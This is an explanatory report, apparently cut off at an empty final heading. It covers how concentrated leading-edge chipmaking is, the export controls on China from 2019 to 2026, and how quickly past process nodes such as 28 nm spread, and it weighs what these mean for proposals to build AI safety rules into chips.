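# How long control of advanced chipmaking lasts: the spread of process technology and what it means for safety rules built into hardware

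## What is a chokepoint in chipmaking, and why would AI safety rules depend on one?

Computer chips are small pieces of silicon that carry up to tens of billions of electrical switches, called transistors. Very few companies, in very few countries, can make the most advanced chips, and they all buy a crucial machine from the same Dutch supplier. Since 2019 the Netherlands, the United States and Japan have used this concentration to restrict what Chinese chipmakers may buy. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to use it for safety, by making every advanced chip enforce rules on its own use. How much either policy can achieve depends on how long the concentration lasts, and earlier generations of the technology have spread to other companies and countries.

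### From wafer to chip

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon that is 30 centimetres across in modern factories. The factory, or "fab", builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, washes part of the film away, and then etches or adds material where the surface is bare. An advanced wafer goes through dozens of these cycles before a saw cuts it into separate chips.

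The projection step is lithography, and light limits how fine its patterns can be. Engineers work with a simple formula for the smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance from one printed line to the next:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Better films and masks reduce the factor k₁, but it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The best of them, immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives them a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm.

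A fab without EUV can still print lines finer than 36 nm through multi-patterning, which splits one layer into two or more coarser patterns and prints them in turn, each slightly offset from the last. This takes extra machine time, each pass has to land within a few nanometres of the one before, and every added step is another chance to ruin the chip. A fab that has only DUV machines therefore spends more to print fine lines and gets a lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

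Yield matters more for AI than for most uses, because AI processors are large. If fatal defects fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A phone-sized chip of 1 cm² then yields about 90%, and an AI processor of 8 cm² about 45%. With three times the defects, the small chip still yields 74% and the large one only 9%. (The defect rates are illustrative. Makers also rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts.)

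A process node is one generation of chipmaking technology: the machines, the materials and the recipe of many hundreds of steps. The leading edge is the newest node in volume production, which in late 2026 means the nodes called 2 nm. Mature nodes are older ones, usually 28 nm and above. The labels once matched a dimension on the chip, but since about the 2000s they have been only names. Wong and Plummer report in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* that Intel's 10 nm node was roughly equivalent to the 7 nm nodes of its rivals TSMC (Taiwan) and Samsung (South Korea).

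Analysts still disagree about which generation a process belongs to. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) counts Intel's Panther Lake processor, made on Intel's 18A process, as a 2 nm device that reached the market before TSMC had one. Claire Troadec, an analyst at the market-research firm Yole Group, puts 18A level with TSMC's 3 nm. So Intel was either ahead of TSMC or a generation behind, depending on the analyst. TSMC started commercial 3 nm production in early 2023, according to Wong and Plummer, and TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) dates TSMC's first 2 nm revenue to the second quarter of 2026. The two generations are therefore about three years apart, and an estimate of a chipmaker's lag based on labels alone can be wrong by that much.

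Factory databases give an incomplete picture of chipmaking capability. OECD's *The chip landscape* calls feature size "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a fab is, and it found that Samsung's website listed eleven logic nodes, while one commercial dataset listed five and another listed eight. The OECD also expects Chinese capacity to be higher than its estimates, since Chinese firms have little reason to publish what they can do.

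### Who can make the newest chips

Many chip designers, including Nvidia, own no fabs and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives TSMC 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Those shares cover all nodes, and the leading edge is even more concentrated. TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue that quarter from nodes of 7 nm and below (8% from 2 nm, 33% from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm and 10% from 7 nm), according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Troadec assigns the vast majority of the world's capacity below 10 nm to TSMC and Samsung and names Intel as the only other active competitor in advanced logic, the processors that do the computing. She puts China's share of foundry capacity at about 21%, mostly at mature nodes. SMIC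 has nonetheless made some 7 nm-class chips with DUV machines, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only commercial competitors at the leading edge but not the only companies able to make chips below 10 nm.

Part of this concentration is voluntary. Wong and Plummer note that two large foundries, UMC and GlobalFoundries, chose not to invest at the leading edge, and that nodes below 10 nm made up less than 5% of world manufacturing capacity in 2019. Cars, power supplies and most electronics use chips made with older processes.

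One step further up the supply chain, ASML of the Netherlands is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports 17 EUV sales in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) gives a forecast of about 65 standard EUV machines for the year, up from 44 in 2025. That is few enough that a government could track every new one. By contrast, ASML sold 85 DUV machines in the same quarter, Nikon of Japan also makes them, and Chinese buyers accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales.

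A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that denying access to it stops production downstream. EUV lithography is the clearest case. A supplier with a large market share is not a chokepoint if its customers can switch to another in time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, may also be a chokepoint. Some experts regard it as a key obstacle to Chinese production of AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

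Leverage is the power to make others comply by threatening to deny them access to a chokepoint. It belongs more to governments than to companies, because ASML would sell to China if the law allowed it. Leverage can also continue after a machine is sold. More than 300 ASML machines operate in China, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields there would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing them.

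A commodity node, the opposite of a chokepoint, is one that several makers in several countries sell to any buyer at close to cost. TSMC's most advanced nodes are far from that point, judging by the 66.4% gross margin Toyo Keizai reports for the company, while Troadec describes prices falling steeply at nodes above 10 nm. But an old node is not necessarily a commodity, because many "mature" chips are made on special processes for sensors, radio or power control. The OECD points out that a foundry's 40 nm radio process is of little use to a customer who needs a 40 nm power-management process. In memory, by contrast, chips from different vendors are largely interchangeable, but three companies make nearly all DRAM, the main type.

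### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has still shipped none there. The United States at first targeted named companies. In 2020 it required licences from any chipmaker, in any country, that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department shifted its focus to technology, requiring a licence for American equipment bound for any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors (whose channel stands up from the surface like a fin, or runs through the gate); DRAM memory with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less; or NAND flash, the storage memory, with 128 layers or more. Japan added licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same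 for its more capable immersion DUV machines that September. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to HBM, tools for advanced packaging and 140 more companies.

The 2022 rule specifies a transistor shape as well as a nanometre figure, so a logic fab cannot escape it by relabelling its node. The memory limits are easier to avoid. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that ChangXin Memory (CXMT), a Chinese DRAM maker, recalculated the features of its chips so that the chips would fall outside those limits.

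The US has both tightened and loosened a parallel set of rules on finished chips. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, then did the same to the slower versions Nvidia designed for China. In August 2025 it approved sales of a later model, the H20, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. On 16 November 2026 it extended its controls to rented computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe the new rule, which requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre that later starts to serve such customers. The chairman of the House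 Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years.

Washington's leverage over the world's strongest chokepoint, the Dutch company ASML, depends on how far the Dutch government cooperates or how far Washington is willing to impose its own law. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on DUV machines and would have the United States impose its own limits on any that refused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable between partners.

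### Rules that the chip enforces

An export control applies at the point of sale. After that, the seller has little control over how the chip is used or where it ends up. Hardware enforcement builds the rule into the chip itself. In the simplest design, a small circuit on the chip checks at intervals for a digitally signed licence. A regulator holds the signing key and renews the licence for owners who comply. If the licence expires, the chip slows drastically or stops. More ambitious designs would have the chip count its own computations, or run a program only if given a mathematical proof that the program meets some standard.

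Chips already have some of the parts that built-in safety rules would need. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused in at manufacture and checks the signature on its own firmware. However, Ansari (2026) surveys twenty mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates off-switches and on-chip meters as technically plausible but still in need of research and development.

An enforcement circuit doesn't benefit the chip's buyer, and even an honest owner loses a little by having it. An owner who intends to break the rules would pay extra for a chip without it, and could buy one if even one maker of capable chips stayed outside the scheme. The rule would then bind mainly owners who would have complied anyway. This is why the proposal needs a chokepoint. As long as three companies make nearly all advanced logic chips, a handful of governments can regulate every maker that matters, and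 the November 2026 rule already creates something close to the control needed. Under it, fabs and packaging firms need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the Commerce Department recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". Regulators could make an enforcement circuit a condition of that recognition, and designers without their own fabs would have few other ways to get their chips made.

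A scheme can do some good without covering every maker, because an outsider that produces a few thousand slow chips a year weakens it less than one that produces millions of fast ones. Chips sold before the rule would also remain free of it until they wore out or became too outdated to matter. A more difficult problem is that enforcement gives states a reason to leave. Ansari expects many of them to find remote control over their chips unacceptable, and the surest way for them to avoid a foreign off-switch is to build their own fabs.

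### One to two decades

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take four more years to spread through the world's data centres. A working regime would therefore take five and a half to eight years from the decision to build it. Ansari judges that the period in which manufacturing stays concentrated enough is roughly as long, and is shrinking.

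A simple hypothesis is that every node becomes a commodity one to two decades after its first volume production. The 2 nm nodes of 2026 would then become commodities between 2036 and 2046, which leaves time for a regime that takes eight years to build. The 7 nm node may not leave enough time. TSMC brought it into volume production in 2018 and used it to make Nvidia's A100, a chip that the United States considered dangerous enough to control. On the same hypothesis, 7 nm would become a commodity between 2028 and 2038. A regime started in 2027 would be in place between mid-2032 and 2035, possibly after 7 nm had become a commodity.

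The hypothesis leaves out who a node has to spread to, which matters more for hardware enforcement than the date. Even if ten foundries in allied countries sold a node at cost, their governments could still bind all of them to the rules. But a single fab in a country that rejects the rules breaks the scheme, even if the node is far from a commodity. The useful measure is therefore often one particular follower's lag, the years between a node's first volume production anywhere and that follower's own.

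The scale of production is just as uncertain. Wong and Plummer write that by 2022 SMIC had generally made nothing below 10 nm for sale, apart from a cryptocurrency-mining chip that outside analysts credited with some features of a finer node. Such a chip proves that a factory has the know-how, but it is weak evidence that the factory can make large AI processors by the hundred thousand, because good yields are much harder to achieve with those.

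Resistance is the hardest of these to judge from the past. For decades chip technology spread mostly with its owners' consent, through licences, joint ventures and sales of machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024 as the controls took hold. Past lags may therefore underestimate how long technology takes to spread when governments try to stop it. They may also overestimate it, because a country that cannot buy machines has more reason to build its own. The Dutch government makes this argument against the MATCH Act, fearing that a wider ban would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

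## How long have past generations of chip technology taken to spread?

SMIC, China's largest foundry, reached each node it adopted from 90 nm to 14 nm three to five years after the first chipmaker to do so. Nodes take much longer to become commodities. The 28 nm node, the newest with good price evidence, took about fourteen years. SMIC could legally buy most of the machines it wanted while it was adopting these nodes, so the figures show how fast chip technology spreads when its owners agree to sell it.

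### What counts as making a node

A chipmaker can announce a node well before it produces much. SMIC reported that its 14 nm process entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2019 and contributed 1% of revenue. In Caixin Global's *Leading chipmaker ramps up next generation production as investors buy in* (2020), Sheng Linghai, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated the quarter's output at about 1,000 wafers and 500,000 chips. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so at 500 chips per wafer the average chip was at most about 1.4 cm², closer in size to a phone processor than to a large AI processor. Sheng expected the line to be ready for large-scale production three to six months later. By the end of 2020 SMIC had installed its planned capacity of 15,000 wafers a month for chips with fin-shaped transistors, or FinFETs.

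The 45 nm node took longer to ramp up. It brought in 0.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue at the end of 2011, but SMIC dates mass production to the fourth quarter of 2012, when the share was 2.6%. A year later it was 16.3%. SMIC was four, five or six years behind Intel, depending on which of these dates is used.

The table uses volume production dates for both the first maker and the followers. Where a node has two labels, the makers used slightly different names for the same generation.

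| Node | First volume production | TSMC | SMIC | SMIC's lag behind the first maker | Large makers in 2026 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 (Intel) | – | 2002–2005 | 1–4 years | 4 |
| 90 nm | 2003 (Intel) | 2004 | 2006 | 3 years | 4 |
| 65 nm | 2005 (Intel) | 2005 | 2009 | 4 years | 4 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007 (Intel) | 2008 | 2012 | 5 years | 4 |
| 28 nm | 2011 (TSMC) | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | 5 |
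| 22/20 nm | 2011 (Intel) | 2014 | skipped | – | 3 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 (Intel) | 2015 | 2019 | 5 years | 6 |

Most of these dates could be wrong by a year. The Intel dates down to 45 nm come from WikiChip, an online reference on chips. The 14 nm date is the year Intel presented the process at an engineering conference, according to Washington State University's *Intel's Process Technology*. Intel presented 65 nm a year before it started production and 22 nm a year after, so a conference date can be earlier or later than the start of production. TSMC dates its 90 nm production to the third quarter of 2004, but the 2005 date for 65 nm is based partly on a company plan that promised first production that December.

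SMIC's dates come mostly from its own reports. It says it started mass production at 90 nm in 2006 (SMIC 2007), and it dates 65 nm to the third quarter of 2009. Its start at 130 nm is less clear. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, reports that SMIC's most advanced process in February 2002 was 180 nm. By the last quarter of 2005, 130 nm chips brought in 44% of SMIC's wafer revenue, so production must have started between those dates.

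SMIC's lag behind Intel seems to grow a little, from three years at 90 nm to five at 14 nm, but errors of a year on either side could produce that pattern. TSMC is a better comparison than Intel because it competes with SMIC for the same customers. SMIC was two years behind TSMC at 90 nm and four years behind at 65, 40, 28 and 14 nm. Some richer companies followed faster. At 65 nm, the Japanese firm Fujitsu started production one year after Intel, and Texas Instruments started two years after Intel.

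Whether 28 nm counts as its own generation matters more than the errors in the dates. TSMC skipped 32 nm, which Intel had introduced in 2009, and went straight from 40 nm to 28 nm. If 28 nm is a version of 32 nm, the generation began two years earlier and SMIC's lag was six years.

The last column of the table gives lower bounds. TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries and SMIC make chips at nearly every node in the table (counting GlobalFoundries' 55 nm process as a version of 65 nm). Samsung also makes 28 nm and 14 nm chips, and Intel makes 14 nm. Many smaller companies make chips at the older nodes, but nobody has a reliable count of them because the commercial databases disagree about which nodes a fab runs. The OECD therefore prefers broad ranges, and its data for September 2025 include 244 fabs able to make logic chips at 20 nm or above and 48 able to make them below 20 nm.

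### What the two American audits measured

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared Chinese and American chipmaking in 2002 and 2008. For the earlier audit, its staff spoke to more than 170 people in industry, government and universities, and visited fabs in China. They compared feature sizes, the sizes of the components on a chip, in microns (1 micron is 1,000 nm).

GAO's figures become easier to compare when converted into generations. GAO defines a new generation as a reduction of about 28% in feature size, so each generation's features are 0.72 times as large as the last. The gap in generations is then:

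gap = ln(Chinese size ÷ US size) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.72)

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 2008 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 1.1 |

The formula reproduces the five generations that GAO's industry experts gave for the mid-1980s. GAO's headline finding was that the gap had narrowed from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Its own figures, though, show that China fell further behind until the mid-1990s, then made up more than five generations in about seven years.

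GAO's "two years or less" measures how far behind China was at one moment, which is shorter than the lag between American and Chinese firms reaching the same node. American firms had reached 0.18 micron by 1999 and China reached it in 2001 or 2002, a lag of about two or three years. The same figures suggest a lag of four or five years at 0.35 micron. A follower "one generation behind" may be further back than the phrase implies, because it may have only just started on its node while the leader has been on the next one for some time.

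Foreign companies did much of the work that closed the gap. Of the eight newest large fabs in China in 2002, five were joint ventures with foreign partners, including Philips of the Netherlands and NEC of Japan, and foreign investors alone had paid for the other three. One of those three was SMIC, which GAO listed as having no Chinese ownership and a management of Taiwanese nationals. SMIC was the only one of the eight with a 0.18 micron process, so the Chinese figure for 2001–02 reflects a single foreign-funded company that was not yet running at full capacity. GAO's experts thought some Chinese fabs could push their machines to 0.13 micron, but that was an estimate of what the machines could do.

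Governments allowed this spread. GAO found that the United States approved most licences to export chipmaking equipment to China, although its officials aimed in practice to keep China two generations behind. Europe and Japan also licensed exports of machines at least two generations more advanced than the 0.50 micron threshold in the international control list. GAO therefore measured spread that happened with the owners' consent, not spread that happened despite controls.

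The gap had stopped shrinking by the time of GAO's second audit, *Export Controls* (2008). SMIC could produce 65 nm chips in July 2008, while American companies were producing 45 nm chips, a gap GAO put at one generation, or one to two years. SMIC itself dates its mass production at 65 nm to the third quarter of 2009, about four years after Intel's. GAO had again measured from a milestone earlier than mass production, and so found a shorter lag.

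The 2008 audit also looked at ordinary Chinese factories. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, estimated that 82% of China's capacity in 2006 was four to seven generations behind the leading edge, at 500 to 180 nm, and about 7% was within one generation. So a country's best fab can catch up quickly while most of its industry remains generations behind.

Chinese fabs also could not have kept up without foreign machines. About 97% of their equipment spending in 2006 went to foreign suppliers, and no Chinese company made the lithography machines they needed. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, the US Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences to export chipmaking equipment and materials to China. SMIC obtained a licence from IBM for a 45 nm process in December 2007 but took another five years to reach mass production at that node, so a follower evidently still has a lot to do after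 licensing a leader's process.

### One node in full: 28 nm, 2011 to 2026

TSMC put its 28 nm process into volume production in October 2011. In its announcement, carried in TechPowerUp's *TSMC 28 nm Technology in Volume Production* (2011), the company claimed to be the first foundry to do so. The process had four versions, for uses from fast processors to low-power phone chips, and three were already in production.

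Competitors followed quickly. DigiTimes reported in September 2011 that GlobalFoundries planned to start volume production in the first quarter of 2012 and had orders from more than 30 customers. UMC had three versions on offer by the time SMIC was starting its own, according to the industry site SemiWiki. It added that SMIC had reportedly built its transistor gates in the same order of steps as TSMC to be compatible, which made it easier for customers to move a design from one foundry to the other.

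In July 2014 SMIC's customer Qualcomm, an American designer of phone processors, announced that it was working with SMIC on 28 nm technology and expected this to speed up the process's development (Qualcomm 2014). SMIC produced its first 28 nm Qualcomm processor that December (SMIC 2014) and announced in August 2015 that the chip was in mainstream smartphones (SMIC 2015). It then had to move the process from its Shanghai fab to a joint-venture fab in Beijing, where it reported mass production in June 2016 (SMIC 2016). Even with its own engineers and recipe, SMIC took eighteen months to get from its first 28 nm processor to volume production at a second site.

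By then at least five companies in Taiwan, South Korea, China, Germany and Singapore were making 28 nm chips, and the foundries behind TSMC were earning less per wafer. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports figures from the research firm IC Insights showing that between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer rose 13% at TSMC but fell 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC. These figures are averages over all of a company's nodes and also depend on the mix of chips it sells, so they are only weak evidence about 28 nm. But they fit a market in which the followers competed on price while TSMC moved on to 7 nm.

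The best evidence on 28 nm prices covers 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC* reports that SMIC cut the price of a 28 nm wafer early that year from about $2,500 to about $1,500. Later in the year, with its fabs more than 95% full, SMIC raised prices by roughly 10%, which would put a wafer at about $1,650.

SMIC does not publish its costs by node, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 21% in 2025. If 28 nm wafers had earned that margin at the old price of $2,500, each would have cost about $1,975 to make, and SMIC would have lost money on every wafer it sold at $1,500. The real cost is probably different, but the 40% price cut was about twice SMIC's average margin, so 28 nm wafers probably did not sell for much more than they cost. Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's expansion as state-backed and largely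 insulated from the need to earn a commercial return. The low price may therefore reflect a state-backed price war rather than a maturing industry, although buyers pay the same in both cases.

The low price does not extend to everything made at 28 nm. Plain logic is a commodity, but some other chips are specialised and face much less competition. UMC, for example, has more than 90% of the market for 28 nm chips that drive small display panels. These chips need a special high-voltage version of the process.

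More makers and more capacity are on the way. SMIC is building or has just finished four large fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing and Tianjin, with a combined target of about 340,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above. UMC opened a $5 billion fab in Singapore in 2025 and expects volume production of 22 and 28 nm chips there this year, at up to 30,000 wafers a month. It also makes 28 nm chips at Xiamen, in China, so a chip is often made outside its maker's home country. Location usually matters more to a government that wants to impose rules on fabs, because inspectors and courts work within borders.

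Tata Electronics is building a fab in Dholera, in the Indian state of Gujarat, using process technology from the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip. It plans to make chips at nodes from 110 nm down to 28 nm. The OECD expects India to add more capacity than any other country outside the established chipmaking economies. The time 28 nm takes to spread depends on who is following. The lag was about one year for GlobalFoundries and four for SMIC, and it will be sixteen for India if Tata reaches volume production at that node in 2027.

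Prices have stopped falling for the moment. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that UMC, Powerchip and two other makers of older chips were preparing increases of up to 10% for the spring of 2026. One reason is that TSMC is converting some of its 40 to 90 nm capacity to packaging AI processors, which leaves fewer wafers for other chips. Commodity prices normally rise and fall with spare capacity, and a 10% increase after a 40% cut does not mean that 28 nm is scarce again.

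### Why fewer firms make each new node

Each new node has had fewer makers than the last. In 2001, when 130 nm was the leading edge, 18 chipmakers had fabs that could produce it, according to a count by the consultancy IBS in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. For 65 nm, WikiChip's *65 nm lithography process* lists eleven companies but only six processes, because several firms had pooled their development work. IBM, for example, shared one process with Toshiba, Sony and AMD and another with Samsung, Infineon and Chartered. (The list is incomplete, since it leaves out both UMC and SMIC.)

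When SMIC was preparing its 14 nm line in 2019, only five other foundries had FinFET processes, according to *SMIC: 14nm FinFET in Risk Production*. Below 10 nm, there are now three commercial competitors, or four makers counting SMIC. These figures are not directly comparable, because IBS counted every chipmaker and the 2019 figure covers only foundries, but the fall from eighteen to three or four would be clear under any definition.

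This might mean that newer nodes spread more slowly because they are harder to copy, or that some companies could make them but choose not to. The difference matters for leverage because a node that only three companies know how to make is difficult for anyone else to get, while any government willing to pay can get one that other companies are able to make.

There is good evidence that demand has played a large part in how quickly new nodes spread. An expert interviewed by Communications of the ACM said that, according to some people in the industry, the cost of each transistor stopped falling and began to rise somewhere below 22 or 14 nm. Until then, a newer node could usually make the same circuit for less money. Without that saving, only products that need the highest speed or the lowest power use have a reason to move, and the expert described a growing number of customers who see no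 need for the newest process. Transistor design also changed at about that point. Nodes down to 28 nm mostly use flat transistors, but below 22 nm chipmakers need FinFETs, which the OECD says make chips more complex and expensive to design and produce.

The cost of fabs also reduced the number of chipmakers. According to SVMI, by 2010 many companies that had always made their own chips could no longer afford to keep up, and either sent some of their production to foundries or closed their fabs. Their products moved to TSMC and its rivals, so demand for new nodes could grow while the number of makers fell. Modern fabs also have to be big to pay for themselves. The OECD puts the average advanced logic fab at 72,000 wafers a month, measured in the older and smaller 20-centimetre size, against 47,000 for a mature logic fab. A company with a modest number of customers might learn the process and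 still be unable to fill the factory.

GlobalFoundries is the clearest case of a capable company that stopped moving to newer processes. It was already making FinFET chips when it cancelled its 7 nm programme in 2018, and it still sells a 12 nm process. UMC makes 14 nm chips only in small volumes. Neither company faced export controls. UMC is now returning to this generation with a 12 nm process that it is developing with Intel. Production is due to start in Intel's Arizona fabs in 2027, thirteen years after Intel introduced 14 nm. The process is meant for ordinary products such as Wi-Fi and television chips, and enough customers apparently want it for UMC to think it worthwhile.

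Technical difficulty has also limited the spread of advanced chipmaking, mainly in China. China's government has wanted advanced chips for decades, so lack of interest can't explain much of the country's shortfall. In the OECD's data for September 2025, China has the world's largest capacity for mature logic, at 4.23 million wafers a month. For logic below 20 nm it has 0.39 million, against 1.55 million in Taiwan and 0.84 million in the United States. Both Chinese figures include foreign-owned fabs in China. Export controls since 2019 have caused some of the shortfall, and the OECD's data can't separate their effect from that of technical difficulty.

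Before the controls, SMIC was four years behind TSMC at 65 nm and still four years behind at 14 nm, which suggests that newer nodes were not much harder for a determined follower to copy. But SMIC had state support, access to foreign machines and customers willing to share knowledge, so its record doesn't show what an average follower could do. It also skipped the 20 nm node, which TSMC had to develop, and that made it easier to keep the same lag.

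Cost and demand probably explain most of the fall in the number of chipmakers through the 14 nm generation. SMIC's lag stayed steady, which would be unlikely if copying had become much harder, and the companies that left had the skills to continue for at least a while. Below 10 nm the evidence is too mixed to say, because by then the best-funded follower could no longer buy the best machines.

### Which nodes became commodities within two decades

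If chip technology takes one to two decades to spread, a node should be a commodity by its twentieth year. A node doesn't fit this hypothesis if it still has only one or two suppliers at that age, or if its price is still far above the cost of production.

The 130, 90 and 65 nm nodes are more than twenty years old. They meet the criteria for number of makers and countries, and probably for price. No public data series tracks the price of each old node, so the evidence on price comes from companies that make a range of them. In recent results, GlobalFoundries and UMC had gross margins of about 28% and 29%, and SMIC 21%, against 66.4% for TSMC. Gross margin is calculated before research and administrative costs, so margins after those costs are smaller still. Special versions for radio or power control earn more, as they do at 28 nm.

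The 45/40 nm node, which will be twenty years old in 2027, is very likely to pass. At least four large companies make it, with fabs in places including Taiwan, China and Singapore, and they belong to the same low-margin group.

These older nodes are easy tests of the "one to two decades" rule, however. Eighteen companies could make 130 nm chips in the node's first year, so the technology was never limited to a few suppliers and had little further to spread. It may have become a commodity well before it was ten years old, but this can't be checked without early prices. Even if the rule holds for 130 nm, that is weak evidence that it holds for a node that starts with three makers, as today's leading edge does.

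The 28 nm node is a better test because it began with a single foundry. Within about five years, several companies in several countries were making it. For plain logic, its price came close to cost in early 2025, in its fourteenth year, which is near the middle of the range. That date depends heavily on the price part of the definition. Someone who cares only whether buyers can find another supplier would date the change to about 2016, after five years, and would conclude that the hypothesis predicts too slow a spread.

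The 22/20 nm node does not fit the test well. TSMC was the main foundry to offer 20 nm, and few of its rivals followed. Some foundries now sell 22 nm processes, but these differ more from one another than 28 nm processes do. GlobalFoundries builds its version on a special layered wafer, while UMC's is a refinement of its 28 nm process. Customers can't treat them as the same product, so 22 nm may remain a set of specialised processes and never become a commodity.

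It is too early to judge 16/14 nm. Intel introduced it in 2014, so the hypothesis's 20-year period ends in 2034. Six companies make it, but UMC's output is small, and no public price evidence is comparable to SMIC's 28 nm cut. Since 2023, SMIC has reported its 14 nm and 28 nm revenue together, so outsiders can no longer see how much 14 nm it sells. UMC's 12 nm process, if it arrives on time, will add competition from 2027. Export controls will make the result harder to interpret, because SMIC could start a price war like the one at 28 nm only with machines it already owns, buys elsewhere or gets from Chinese suppliers.

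## What carries chipmaking technology from one firm to another?

SMIC had a lot of outside help in keeping its lag behind TSMC to four years. It bought foreign machines, licensed a process from IBM, developed its 28 nm node with Qualcomm, and hired a research chief who had worked for both TSMC and Samsung. Most followers have learned in the same ways, through machines, licences, engineers, and the customers and suppliers they share with the leader. Written instructions for a process are not enough, because they don't cover everything that makes a fab productive.

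### What the instructions leave out

A chipmaking recipe lists hundreds of steps, with settings such as temperature, gas mixture and time for each. A new fab that follows the recipe exactly will still ruin most of its first chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that as much as 90% of output can be faulty when a new chip enters production, and that experience can bring this below 10%. They cite an OECD estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64K DRAM chip in 1982.

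A chipmaking process is hard to transfer partly because it has so many steps. Suppose a process has 500 steps. If each step leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, the yield is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If each leaves 99.5% unharmed, the yield falls to about 8%. Engineers therefore have to find and remove very small faults at every step, and many of these faults come from the particular machines, water and chemicals in one building.

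The steps also affect each other. If the lithography in one fab prints lines two nanometres too wide, its engineers can lengthen the etching step to trim them. If a second fab prints lines at the right width but copies the longer etching time, its lines will end up too thin. An advanced wafer takes two to three months to pass through a fab, so engineers can wait weeks to find out whether a change worked.

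Even a company that owns a process can lose some of this knowledge when it moves the process between its own sites. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, part of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the place where they developed it. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when the development site was near the factory and had the same equipment. SMIC's slow transfer of its 28 nm process from Shanghai to Beijing fits this finding.

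IBM had some success in sharing yield improvements between distant plants. In the early 1980s, its engineers in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, compared the components of their yield losses on the same memory chip, and yields rose at both plants. But IBM owned both plants, and their engineers could show each other everything. The economist John Tilton concluded in 1971, in a passage that Irwin and Klenow quote, that much of the learning could move between companies only with technical help from the firm that had it.

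### Machines and the engineers who service them

Toolmakers develop their machines with leading chipmakers and then sell them to others, so rivals can buy some of what the leaders have learned. Buyers of an etching or lithography machine also get settings that the manufacturer has tested, and engineers who install and maintain it. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024 working paper, revised February 2026) gives the example of TSMC and ASML improving a production step together, after which ASML may spread the improvement through its dealings with other foundries. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because its data can't show which channel the knowledge took.

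China's fabs long bought nearly all their equipment abroad, so they relied heavily on this channel, and they still depend on ASML's servicing. A toolmaker's engineers know their own machine well but know much less about how to tune it to the hundreds of steps before and after it. That is why two fabs with the same equipment can have very different yields.

### Licences and joint ventures

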